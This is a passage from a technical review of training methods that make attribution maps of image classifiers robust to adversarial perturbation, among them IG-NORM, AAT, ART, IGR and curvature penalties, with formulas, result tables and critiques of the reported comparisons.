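A more basic problem is that the optimiser evidently did not minimise the penalty well. Chen and colleagues report that when IG-NORM training stopped on MNIST, the penalty was still between 10 and 20, while the classification loss was typically about 1. They suggest that the second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the architectures may be unsuited to robust attributions. They also report that gradient descent became very unstable as the networks got deeper. The results above therefore show what a partly minimised penalty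 achieves and leave open how much a better optimiser would add.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) reports that IG-NORM gave the best attribution robustness in its comparison, but was sensitive to the initial weights, converged slowly, needed a lot of training time and lost a lot of accuracy. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) builds on the same two-step scheme. Its attack step maximises the loss and the 1-norm of an IG term, but leaves out one of the paper's regularisers because including it would require another IG calculation in every step.

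### Penalising low correlation instead of distance

FAR, the framework of Ivankay and colleagues, generalises the idea to any smooth attribution method A and any smooth measure of dissimilarity D. It offers two objectives. The first adds the attribution penalty to the natural loss:

L(x) + λ · max D(A(x′), Aᵗ(x)).

The second takes the worst case over the loss and the penalty together:

max [L(x′) + λ · D(A(x′), Aᵗ(x))].

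The target map Aᵗ(x) can be the map of the unperturbed image or an explanation supplied as ground truth. The first objective is IG-NORM when D is the 1-norm and the attribution map is IG of the loss with x as the baseline. The second objective is adversarial training when λ = 0.

For their own methods, Ivankay and colleagues use the ordinary IG map with a black baseline, and measure dissimilarity with the Pearson correlation r between the original and the perturbed map:

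D = 1 − (r + 1)/2.

D is 0 for perfectly correlated maps, ½ for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. AAT (adversarial attributional training) uses D in the first objective, and AdvAAT uses it in the second. Wang and Kong (2022) object in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* that Pearson correlation is unstable when the scores in a map vary little. The formula divides by the standard deviations of the two maps, so if these are close to zero, a slight change in the scores can swing r between −1 and 1.

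The table gives the averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

| Dataset | Training | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Natural | 17% | −0.02 | 89.9% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial | 66% | 0.66 | 80.3% | 43.9% |
| | AAT | 86% | 0.70 | 73.7% | 0.4% |
| | AdvAAT | 90% | 0.71 | 72.2% | 24.9% |
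| Restricted ImageNet | Natural | 8% | 0.20 | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial | 81% | 0.78 | 80.0% | 68.2% |
| | AAT | 91% | 0.78 | 88.4% | 0.02% |
| | AdvAAT | 90% | 0.79 | 80.2% | 61.1% |

On Restricted ImageNet, AAT raised top-k intersection from 8% to 91% and lost less than one point of accuracy. Adversarial training without an attribution term reached the same tau but lost more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AAT reduced accuracy much more, from 89.9% to 73.7%. Such losses matter when judging robustness, because a network whose output does not depend on its input has perfectly stable maps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes a model that reaches maximal attribution robustness only once its accuracy has collapsed to chance, so the paper reports accuracy and training time alongside robustness.

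The test was also mild. Ivankay and colleagues attacked the maps with only 7 steps, the same number as in training, while Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 in their attack. A longer attack might well produce larger changes. Ivankay and colleagues also note that robustness estimates depend on the initial weights.

### Stable maps and fragile predictions

The AAT network on Restricted ImageNet has stable maps under the attribution attack, but a PGD attack makes it misclassify almost every image. This appears to contradict the inequality of Singh and colleagues, which bounds the change in the class score by the 1-norm of the change in its IG map.

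The inequality holds, but AAT doesn't penalise that norm. For example, suppose a map has the scores (3, 2, 1) and the baseline's class score is 0, so the image's class score is 6. If a perturbation shrinks the map to (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the class score drops to 0.6. The 1-norm of the change is 5.4, equal to the drop in the score, but the Pearson correlation and tau between the maps are both exactly 1, and the top-k intersection is 100%. If a competing class has a score of 2 throughout, the prediction changes even though all three measures stay at their maximum. Wang and Kong make the same point about a penalty on the angle between two maps. It doesn't constrain the map's length, so they pair it with an adversarial loss.

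AAT's search for the worst neighbour adds to the effect. The search stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so the penalty covers at most one step beyond the decision boundary. AAT therefore does little to discourage perturbations that change the class. AdvAAT has no such stopping rule and includes the loss in its search, so its adversarial accuracy is far higher.

IG-NORM behaves differently because it does use the 1-norm. By completeness,

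L(x′) ≤ L(x) + ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁,

so with λ = 1 the IG-NORM objective is never smaller than the adversarial training objective, and minimising it also pushes down the worst loss. This fits the adversarial accuracy of 81.43% that Chen and colleagues measured on MNIST, even though IG-NORM has no adversarial loss term. The bound is only informative while the penalty is small, however. A penalty of 10 to 20 allows the loss to rise by that much, which is more than enough for a misclassification.

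Ivankay and colleagues conclude from their experiments that adversarial robustness raises attribution robustness, but that the reverse is true only to a limited extent. This conclusion fits AAT but is too broad for attribution penalties in general, because AAT uses a measure that ignores the size of the scores.

### Comparing the maps of two classes

The inequality above concerns a single class score. A misclassification also involves a competitor, whose score may rise while the score and the map of the true class stay as they were. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, therefore look at the maps of both classes. Let I(x, c) be the map for class c, y the true class, and y′ the class that the attacker wants the network to predict. Their interpretation discrepancy is

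D(x, x′) = ½ (‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁).

If the maps satisfy completeness, every successful adversarial example must have

D(x, x′) ≥ ½ (f_y(x) − f_y′(x)),

where f_c is the score of class c. Suppose that an image scores 7 for "monkey" and 3 for "fish". To make the network predict "fish", an attacker has to close a gap of 4 by lowering the first score, raising the second, or both. By completeness, neither score can change by more than the 1-norm of the change in its map. The two norms therefore add up to at least 4, and D is at least 2, however large or small the perturbation is. Conversely, if D stays below half the gap between y and each competing class for every x′ within ε, no perturbation within ε can change the prediction.

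Earlier researchers had constructed adversarial examples that fooled a classifier while barely changing its attribution map, but they had checked the map for only one class. Boopathy and colleagues searched for adversarial examples with the smallest possible discrepancy between the original and adversarial maps. They found that attackers can fairly easily suppress the change in one class's map but have much more difficulty doing so for two classes at once. On a small MNIST network, the median discrepancy was 9.82, close to the median lower bound on it of 8.11.

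Training uses class activation maps (CAM) instead of IG. These maps are weighted sums of the features in the last convolutional layer. They are coarse but take little compute, and they satisfy completeness up to a constant factor. A defender doesn't know which y′ an attacker will choose, so the penalty includes the map changes for all wrong classes, weighted by the probability that the network assigns to each class at x′. The neighbour used as x′ is the one with the largest discrepancy in the Int variant and the one with the largest classification loss in Int2. Both variants add the discrepancy to the natural loss and use no adversarial loss.

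The results below are averages over 200 test images for a small MNIST network trained with ε = 0.3. The last column gives tau between CAM maps before and after an attribution attack.

| Training | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Kendall's tau, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.085 |
| Adversarial | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.857 |
| IG-NORM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.278 |
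| Int with one class | 12.5% | 8.0% | 0.692 |
| Int | 79.0% | 14.0% | 0.913 |
| Int2 | 84.5% | 38.5% | 0.918 |

Int and Int2 made both the maps and the predictions robust, although they penalise only changes in the maps. At the ε used in training, their predictions were almost as robust as those from adversarial training, and their maps were more robust. At ε = 0.4, beyond the training budget, adversarial training failed completely, while Int2 still had 38.5% adversarial accuracy. Restricting the penalty to the true class cut adversarial accuracy from 79.0% to 12.5%, as the theory would suggest.

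The two-class penalty's advantage over the one-class version depended on the network. On a larger CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, the two-class penalty again won clearly, with 27.0% adversarial accuracy against 6.5%. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the one-class version scored slightly higher (26.5% against 21.5%) and adversarial training beat both with 28.5%, but gaps of this size are within sampling error for 200 test images. Boopathy and colleagues also claim that Int outperforms adversarial training on the larger network, but their adversarially trained baseline reached only 17.0% there. The adversarially trained network of Ivankay and colleagues, which had a different architecture and was tested at nearly the same ε, reached 43.9% on CIFAR-10, so a weak baseline may partly explain Int's reported advantage.

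In the test by Boopathy and colleagues, IG-NORM's accuracy was 90.5% after 10 attack steps but 0.5% after 100, so a short attack would have missed the weakness. Attack length alone can't explain the disagreement with Chen and colleagues, who reported 81.43% after 100 steps. Boopathy and colleagues trained a different network and approximated IG with 5 segments instead of 10 to save time. IG-NORM's low tau needs a caveat because they measured it on CAM maps, which IG-NORM does not try to stabilise. Even with the coarser approximation, each epoch of IG-based training took at least four times as long as with Int, and they left the IG methods out for the larger networks because of the computation required.

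### Attempts to separate the two kinds of robustness

The results for AAT show that attribution maps can be stable under an attack while predictions are not. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tried to change attribution robustness while holding adversarial accuracy constant.

Their measure comes from targeted attacks, which push the map of one image towards the map of another. The squared distance that remains at the end counts as the robustness of the network. A larger remaining distance means a less successful attack. For CIFAR-10 they used 150 images, which give 22,350 ordered pairs. To shift this measure they added the term

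λ‖I(x + ζ) − I(x)‖²

to adversarial training, where ζ is random noise. A positive λ makes the map steadier under noise, and a negative λ makes it less steady.

On a small convolutional network, adversarial accuracy stayed at about 35% with ordinary adversarial training, with the positive penalty and with the negative one. The remaining distance was 6.9 × 10⁻⁷, 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ respectively. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness and explanation robustness are not strongly correlated and, more surprisingly, that flattening the map's response to noise makes explanations less robust.

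The measure makes this second conclusion doubtful. The remaining distance depends on how far apart the two maps were at the start, so a network that returned nearly the same map for every image would count as extremely fragile. The starting distances in the experiment were 16.9, 3.6 and 19.0, and the attack left 41%, 36% and 40% of them respectively. On this relative scale the three networks hardly differ. With a ResNet-18 the shares were 68%, 67% and 52%, and the lowest belongs to the negative penalty, which ranks as the most robust in absolute terms. The authors suggest that the differences arise from the starting point of the attack and not from greater difficulty in optimising it. AAT therefore remains the clearer evidence that a network can have one of the two properties without the other, at least for measures that ignore the scale of the scores.

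## Is it enough to control the direction or ranking of attributions?

Measures that ignore the size of attribution scores have a practical justification, because users rarely see the size. Software normally rescales a map before displaying it, so only the relative differences between pixels remain visible. Several groups have therefore trained networks to keep the direction or ranking of a map stable without constraining its scale. On image data these methods often beat adversarial training, but all of them combine the directional penalty with another term, and a second group that repeated the comparison behind the largest reported gain did not reproduce it.

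### Maps that differ only in scale

Top-k intersection and Kendall's tau don't distinguish an attribution map g from 2g, but a distance between maps does. Changing the scores from (3, 2, 1) to (6, 4, 2) gives a 1-norm distance of 6 but no difference that a user would see, while changing them to (2, 3, 1) gives a distance of only 2 but ranks a different pixel first. Wang and Kong show the same effect on real IG maps, with three perturbed maps that are all at a 1-norm distance of 0.7 from the original but have drastically different values of tau.

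*Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* proves that the Euclidean distance between the gradients at two nearby points depends on the scale of the network's output, so training can reduce the distance by shrinking the output. If the last layer is fully connected, multiplying its parameters by 0.01 multiplies every class score, every gradient and therefore this distance by 0.01. The predicted class and the direction of each gradient stay the same. A penalty on the distance would fall sharply, but an attacker could rearrange the displayed map as easily as before.

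The classification loss discourages such shrinking, because smaller scores make the network less confident, but other training terms can encourage it. In a two-layer example from the same paper, a regulariser that rewards uncertain predictions brought the gradients at two neighbouring points closer together mainly by shortening them, and they still pointed in very different directions.

Cosine similarity removes the scale:

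cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine distance is 1 − cos(u, v).

### ART: a gradient that resembles the image

Attributional robustness training (ART), which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does not compare the maps of two images. It trains the gradient map to resemble the image itself. Let g(x) be the gradient of the true class's score. Adding and subtracting the images gives

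g(x + δ) − g(x) = [g(x + δ) − (x + δ)] − [g(x) − x] + δ.

By the triangle inequality, the length of the left side is at most the sum of the three lengths on the right. The first two cannot exceed the largest distance between gradient and image anywhere within the budget, so

max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 · max ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + max ‖δ‖.

If the gradient nearly equals the image throughout the neighbourhood, it cannot change much within it.

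The training loss replaces the Euclidean distance with the cosine distance d, and it adds a comparison with the runner-up, the wrong class i* with the highest score:

L_attr = log(1 + exp(d(g_y, x) − d(g_i*, x))).

This triplet loss falls when the gradient of the true class y aligns more closely with the image and when the gradient of the runner-up class aligns less closely with it. Each training update has four steps.

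1. Start from a random point within ε of the training image.
2. Take three PGD steps that increase L_attr instead of the classification loss.
3. At the resulting image x̃, find the runner-up class and compute both gradients.
4. Update the weights to reduce L(x̃) + λ · L_attr(x̃), with λ = 0.5.

L_attr needs second derivatives, so ART computes it using softplus with β = 50, while the classification loss uses the ordinary ReLU network. Step 4 also trains the classifier on perturbed images. ART therefore includes a form of adversarial training, although it picks the perturbations that most disturb the alignment rather than those that cause errors.

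### From distance to angle

The inequality concerns Euclidean distance, but the loss controls only angles. A gradient could be exactly parallel to the image and a hundred times as long. Its cosine distance from the image would be zero, and the bound would be enormous. Singh and colleagues point out that for vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. This rescues the argument for normalised maps, since angles obey a triangle inequality too:

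angle between g(x) and g(x + δ) ≤ 2 · (largest angle between gradient and image) + angle between x and x + δ.

The resulting guarantee is weak unless the alignment is almost perfect. If every gradient in the neighbourhood has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with its image, each lies within 26° of that image. Two gradients could still be about 52° apart (a cosine similarity of 0.62), and the angle between the two images can add to this.

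The triplet loss is a weaker constraint than that, because it depends only on the difference between the two classes' similarities. Similarities of 0.9 for the true class and −0.1 for the runner-up give the same loss as 0.2 and −0.8. In the second case the true-class gradient is 78° away from the image, and the bound allows the map to turn until it points in nearly the opposite direction.

Singh and colleagues compared several objectives on CIFAR-10, which makes it possible to separate the inequality from the change to angles:

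| Training objective | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the gradient, as a distance | 74.78% | 0.7140 | 91.34% | 15.15% |
| Gradient to image, Euclidean distance | 68.41% | 0.6975 | 91.66% | 16.64% |
| Gradient to image, cosine distance | 91.25% | 0.8928 | 89.21% | 35.95% |
| Triplet loss with the runner-up (ART) | 92.90% | 0.9176 | 89.84% | 37.50% |

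Minimising the bound as derived gave a lower top-k intersection than penalising the change in the gradient directly. Switching to cosine distance raised the intersection by 23 points, and the triplet form added less than two more. Singh and colleagues believe that cosine distance helps because the image and its gradient differ in scale. The experiment supports using angles much more than it supports the bound. It did not test a direct penalty on the angle between the gradients at x and x + δ, so we can't tell how much the resemblance to the image contributes.

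Etmann and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. They suggested a penalty that would raise alignment directly, but warned that one of its terms would also limit the size of the gradient, so any gain in robustness could come from smaller gradients rather than better alignment. Cosine distance avoids this problem because it ignores the gradient's size, but ART also uses perturbed images in its classification loss, which could itself explain a gain in robustness.

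### ART against adversarial training

In the main comparison, Singh and colleagues attacked IG maps on the same networks as in their test of adversarial training.

| Dataset | Training | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 69.00% | 0.7227 | 87.32% | 44.07% |
| | ART | 92.90% | 0.9176 | 89.84% | 37.58% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 39.67% | 0.5556 | 92.84% | 50.12% |
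| | ART | 61.37% | 0.7260 | 95.47% | 43.56% |
| GTSRB | Adversarial | 86.13% | 0.8842 | 98.36% | 87.49% |
| | ART | 91.96% | 0.8934 | 98.47% | 84.66% |
| Flower | Adversarial | 80.84% | 0.8414 | 92.64% | 69.85% |
| | ART | 79.84% | 0.8487 | 93.21% | 33.08% |

ART had the higher top-k intersection on three datasets and the higher accuracy on all four. On SVHN, where adversarial training had reduced the intersection, ART restored it to about the level of natural training (60.43%) and raised tau well above that of natural training. On Flower, the two methods were nearly equal on both attribution measures, but ART had much lower adversarial accuracy, with 45 of 136 images correct instead of 95.

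ART's advantage on CIFAR-10 also held under the targeted attack. Its original and manipulated IG maps had a top-k intersection of 70.64% and a tau of 0.6476, about twice the values for adversarial training. Under an attack on plain input gradients, ART's intersection was 76.07%, compared with 13.72% for natural training.

ART's lead over IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM is harder to interpret. On GTSRB, ART scored 91.96% and IG-NORM 74.81%, a gap of 17 points. But Singh and colleagues copied the IG-NORM figure from Chen and colleagues, who used a smaller network. Adversarial training alone scored 68.85% on that smaller network and 86.13% on the WideResNet, also a gap of 17 points, so the choice of network could account for the entire difference.

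ART's adversarial accuracy seems to be genuine. On CIFAR-10, a longer attack hardly reduced it, from 37.42% after 100 steps to 37.18% after 500, and it was 44.7% under an attack that uses no gradients. This is consistent with earlier research, summarised in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), which found that enforcing human-like gradients can make predictions more robust. Still, robust predictions and robust attributions compete to some extent. When Singh and colleagues also included the classification loss in the search for x̃, adversarial accuracy rose to 52.31%, above that of adversarial training, but top-k intersection fell to 74.24%.

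ART also located the birds in CUB-200 better than adversarial training did. With a ResNet-50, the box around the high scores in the gradient map was correct for 82.65% of images with ART, compared with 66.73% with adversarial training. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. With ART, both the box and the predicted species were correct for 65.22% of images, compared with 62.29% reported for ADL, a specialised localisation method, on a somewhat different network.

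ART improved the gradient map, which it trains to look like the picture, but not the coarser class activation map of the same classifier. When Singh and colleagues drew the boxes from class activation maps, ART scored 58.87% and natural training 60.37%. On a VGG network, the gradient map improved only from 72.54% to 76.50%.

### Black pixels, dark objects and input scaling

Ivankay and colleagues object that ART ties the explanation to the brightness of the pixels. A black pixel has the value 0, so its product with any gradient is 0. In their view, ART therefore provides no training target for the large black areas of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They add that ART trains for large gradients at white pixels, where saturation tends to make gradients small.

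The first point holds for an inner product but not quite for ART's cosine distance. For a two-pixel image (1, 0), the gradient (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 with the image, while the gradient (1, 1) has a similarity of only 0.71, because the score at the black pixel makes the gradient longer. The loss therefore pushes the true class's gradient towards zero at black pixels. This may be a poor target, because black pixels can matter a great deal to the classifier, such as those in the gaps of a handwritten 3 that would make it an 8 if filled in.

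The objection about scaling is sound. Suppose a programmer encodes pixels from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so the image (1, 0) becomes (1, −1). If the network's first layer is adjusted to match, its predictions and the direction of its gradient stay the same. But the cosine similarity between a gradient in the direction (1, 0) and the image falls from 1 to 0.71. ART would then encourage a negative gradient at the black pixel, whereas it would encourage a positive one if pixels were encoded from 0.2 to 1.

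Ivankay and colleagues trained ART themselves on the two datasets and obtained these averages over three runs:

| Training | MNIST, top-k | MNIST, tau | Fashion-MNIST, top-k | Fashion-MNIST, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 52% | 0.19 | 71% | 0.58 |
| ART, pixels from 0 to 1 | 52% | 0.40 | 48% | 0.60 |
| ART, pixels from −1 to 1 | 58% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.45 |
| AAT | 76% | 0.72 | 80% | 0.82 |

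ART was far behind AAT, the paper's own correlation penalty, and its adversarial accuracy on MNIST was 2.6%. But ART led on the photographs of Restricted ImageNet, with a top-k intersection of 92% and a tau of 0.86. This pattern fits the idea that large black areas cause trouble. However, the new encoding, which gave black pixels a nonzero value, brought little improvement, so a missing signal at zero can't be the whole explanation.

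*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* describes a related failure, in which an attribution map that resembles the image draws attention away from the object when the object is darker than its surroundings or there are bright pixels elsewhere in the picture.

Wang and Kong later trained ART on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ran a 200-step attack, compared with the 50 steps Singh and colleagues had used. Wang and Kong report a top-k intersection of 70.44% for ART and 72.21% for adversarial training, so ART no longer had its 24-point lead. It remained ahead on tau, with 0.6875 against 0.5578. The two groups also chose different values of k, 100 and 1,000. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so two unrelated maps with one score per value would share about a third of their top 1,000 by chance. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ART's intersection was even lower than natural training's.

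### Penalties that depend on the pixel

Two regularisers from *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, which appeared at AAAI in 2021, control the shape of the map and treat pixels differently according to their scores. The first one turns the IG scores for the true class and for the runner-up into probability distributions over the pixels, P_true and P_other, by means of a softmax. With u as the uniform distribution, it equals

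KL(u ‖ P_other) − KL(u ‖ P_true),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Minimising this quantity spreads the runner-up's map evenly over the image and concentrates the true class's map on a few pixels.

The softmax makes this term sensitive to scale. The scores (2, 0) and (4, 0) are the same once normalised, but their divergences from the uniform distribution are 0.43 and 1.33. A network can therefore reduce the penalty partly by increasing the true class's scores.

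The second regulariser uses each pixel's original score a and its change Δ under the perturbation. If the change has the opposite sign to the score, the pixel adds |Δ| to the penalty. If the signs agree, it adds |a·Δ|, on the reasoning that a change which reinforces the original score does less harm. A score of 0.5 that falls by 0.1 thus adds 0.1, and one that rises by 0.1 adds 0.05. This weighting penalises increases in small scores very little. A pixel whose score rises from 0.05 to 0.15 adds only 0.005, although its score has tripled and it may now enter the top k.

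The paper's formula for Δ equates the difference between the two IG maps with the IG scores along the direct path from the original image to the perturbed one. The totals agree by completeness, but the individual scores can differ. For f = x₁x₂ and a black baseline, moving from (1, 1) to (1, 2) changes the IG map by (0.5, 0.5), while the scores along the direct path are (0, 1).

Training adds both regularisers, with a weight of 1, to the classification loss at the perturbed image. The table compares the result with IG-SUM-NORM on the same architectures.

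| Dataset | Top-k: IG-SUM-NORM → both regularisers | Tau: IG-SUM-NORM → both regularisers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.45% → 81.00% | 0.3111 → 0.3494 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.08% → 81.50% | 0.6747 → 0.7216 |
| GTSRB | 74.04% → 77.15% | 0.7684 → 0.7889 |
| Flower | 66.33% → 69.50% | 0.7974 → 0.8121 |

These are the paper's claimed margins of roughly 3% to 9%. The baselines are identical to Chen and colleagues' figures, although the paper describes its values as medians. Adversarial accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points, accuracy did not fall, and training took at most 20% to 25% longer. The Flower test set is small, so a gain of 3 points on it means little. In a separate test with a WideResNet, the difference on Flower was much larger, at 95.50% against 79.84% for ART, but on GTSRB the two methods were almost equal, at 92.14% and 91.96%.

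Either regulariser alone provided much of the benefit. On MNIST, the top-k intersection was 76.62% with only the first, 77.88% with only the second, and 81.00% with both.

The paper also examines whether the maps became stable by departing from the original explanation. On Flower, their Spearman correlation with the maps of a naturally trained network was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for IG-SUM-NORM and 0.72 for adversarial training. This suggests less distortion if the naturally trained network is the right reference. It may not be, since a network that uses different features should have different maps.

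### Cosine similarity as a stand-in for Kendall's tau

Wang and Kong chose cosine similarity as a smooth substitute for Kendall's tau in training and supported the choice with a theorem. Let Y be the natural map, modeled as random with positive scores, and let X and X′ be two perturbed maps without negative scores. Suppose X can be turned into X′ through a series of small operations, each of which swaps two scores or shrinks one, and none of which increases the cosine similarity with Y. Then the expected tau with Y is at least as high for X as for X′.

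The proof assumes that such a chain exists. In simulations with up to ten features, Wang and Kong found one at least 80% of the time. They argue that the number of possible chains rises drastically with more features, but searching for one becomes impractical. A step in the proof also requires any two features to be equally likely to have the higher score, which is doubtful for photographs with the object in the centre.

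Since the theorem concerns an average over natural maps, it gives no guarantee for a particular map, especially if a few scores dominate. Take the natural map (10, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and two perturbed versions:

| Perturbed map | Cosine similarity | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.999 | −0.2 |
| (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |

Cosine similarity depends mainly on the largest scores, while tau weights every pair of pixels equally. A user who looks only at the brightest spots might well prefer cosine similarity, but for that user it is no longer a substitute for tau.

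The integrated gradients regulariser (IGR) adds the cosine distance between two IG maps to an adversarial loss:

L(x̃) + λ · [1 − cos(IG(x), IG(x̃))].

To save time, IGR reuses the perturbed image x̃ that the adversarial method has already found, rather than searching for the one that turns the map furthest. Wang and Kong combined IGR with standard adversarial training and with two variants, TRADES and MART. TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs for x and x̃, and MART gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong. The table shows results after a 200-step attack. In each cell, the first figure is for the base method alone and the second is with IGR added.

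| Dataset | Base method | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial | 34.35% → 33.40% | 0.1846 → 0.1582 |
| | TRADES | 36.37% → 56.13% | 0.2127 → 0.4537 |
| | MART | 32.50% → 37.34% | 0.1261 → 0.1854 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 32.00% → 53.36% | 0.1516 → 0.3750 |
| | TRADES | 57.01% → 80.62% | 0.2582 → 0.6565 |
| | MART | 58.57% → 57.97% | 0.4262 → 0.4317 |
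| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 72.21% → 73.37% | 0.5578 → 0.5775 |
| | TRADES | 78.28% → 80.26% | 0.6903 → 0.6940 |
| | MART | 76.11% → 76.56% | 0.6192 → 0.6328 |

IGR improved 15 of the 18 results. Combined with TRADES, it raised top-k intersection by 20 percentage points on MNIST and 24 on Fashion-MNIST. Combined with standard adversarial training, it made both measures slightly worse on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the most realistic of the three datasets, the base method mattered more than IGR. IGR added at most 2 points to any base method there, and TRADES alone, which has no attribution term, roughly matched IG-SUM-NORM (78.28% and 78.70%).

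The effect on predictions was mostly small. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose in eight of nine comparisons, usually by less than a point. With standard adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, however, IGR made attributions much more robust, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 89.75% to 80.98%.

Wang and Kong explain the mechanism through the neurons. For a network with one hidden layer, they show that the cosine similarity between the two IG maps is approximately

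P(neuron active for both images) / √[P(active for x) · P(active for x̃)].

If the perturbation switches neurons on or off, the maps point in different directions. The derivation assumes independent Gaussian weights, as in an untrained network, and images whose pixel values vary little. Measurements on trained networks agree with it at least qualitatively. IGR raised the ratio in every case, with the largest increases under TRADES. For standard adversarial training on MNIST, where IGR had failed to help, the ratio rose only from 0.40 to 0.43.

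### Aligning gradients without a worst-case search

*Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, published at AAAI in 2023, compares the gradients at x and at a nearby point directly, which is the kind of penalty missing from the ART experiment. Its cosine criterion is half the cosine distance between the two gradients, so it runs from 0 for equal directions to 1 for opposite ones. For a twice differentiable function and a small perturbation of length ε, the paper proves that

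cosine criterion ≤ (ε‖H‖ + terms of order ε²) / ‖∇g(x + δ)‖,

where H is the input Hessian and ‖H‖ its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. ReLU networks do not meet the condition of differentiability, but softplus networks do.

A small Hessian is not enough, because the bound depends on the ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient's length. Suppose that the Hessian norm is 20, the gradient's length is 10 and ε is 0.1. The gradient can move by about 2, so the bound is about 0.2. If the output is scaled down by a factor of 100, the gradient can move by only about 0.02, but its length is also only 0.1, so the bound is still about 0.2. Training has to reduce the Hessian norm relative to the gradient's length to lower the bound.

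The bound is loose. For example, if a gradient of length 10 moves sideways by 2, it turns by 11°, and the criterion is only about 0.01. The theorem shows which quantity training should control, but it gives a poor estimate of the actual change in direction.

The cosine criterion also has a weakness of its own. A network could keep the direction constant within the ε-neighbourhood while the gradient shrinks almost to zero at the edge. Just beyond the edge, it could flip and point the opposite way. The paper therefore keeps the Euclidean distance as a second term:

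L(x) + average over δ of [λ_cos · (cosine criterion) + λ₂ · ‖∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x)‖₂].

The cosine term aligns the gradients, and the Euclidean term stabilises training. The method draws the perturbations δ at random from the ε-neighbourhood instead of searching for them with an attack, which avoids the many gradient steps that ART and IG-NORM use for that search. But the penalty may miss a rare direction in which the map changes sharply, so the paper refers to probable robustness rather than worst-case protection.

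The paper reports much more robust maps than recent baselines on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, without a significant loss of accuracy. It also claims to be the first to verify attribution robustness on a dataset larger than CIFAR-10, but Ivankay and colleagues had trained and tested on Restricted ImageNet in 2020. Its training does take less computation, which makes such experiments more practical.

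### The gap between neighbouring ranks

An attribution map's top-k features can change even when its direction stays almost the same. If the scores (10, 5.01, 5.00) become (10, 5.00, 5.01), the cosine similarity between the two maps is above 0.99999, but their top-2 intersection is only 50%. The ranking is fragile because the second and third scores are nearly equal.

A method can protect the top k features by widening the gap between their scores and those of the other features. If the lowest score in the top k exceeds the highest score outside it by m, and no score changes by m/2 or more, the set of top k features cannot change. Ranking thickness is based on this idea, and Chao Chen and colleagues used it to build the training method R2ET in 2023 and 2024. Unlike cosine similarity, the gap directly affects which features are in the top k, which is what top-k intersection compares. But the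 gap again depends on scale, because doubling all scores doubles both the gaps and the changes. A wide gap only protects the ranking if the gradient changes slowly in comparison, so the curvature of the network still matters.

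## How does a Lipschitz or curvature penalty stabilise attributions?

The input Hessian determines how fast a gradient map changes, so training can stabilise the map by keeping the Hessian small, without comparing two maps. Experiments from 2020 support this idea, but one group tested its networks only against random noise, and another compared its method with what seems to have been a very weak version of adversarial training. An older kind of penalty keeps the gradient's norm small, which limits how far the map can move in absolute terms but doesn't stop the ranking of features from changing.

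### Steepness and curvature

For a small change d in the input, the gradient of a twice differentiable class score f changes by about Hd. H is symmetric, so it lengthens a vector by at most a factor of |λ|max, its largest absolute eigenvalue. To first order, therefore,

‖∇f(x + d) − ∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ |λ|max · ‖d‖₂,

and the most damaging d points along the corresponding eigenvector. The inequality becomes exact if |λ|max is the largest value anywhere on the line from x to x + d, not just the value at x.

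A Lipschitz constant can refer to the network's output or to its gradient:

|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ K_out · ‖d‖₂

‖∇f(x + d) − ∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ K_grad · ‖d‖₂

K_out is the maximum gradient length in the region, and K_grad is the maximum of |λ|max, the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue. Only K_grad limits how fast a gradient map changes. A small K_out means the function is nowhere steep, but two gradients of length K_out can point in opposite directions, however close the two inputs are. For example, 0.001·sin(1000x) has a K_out of 1 but a K_grad of 1,000.

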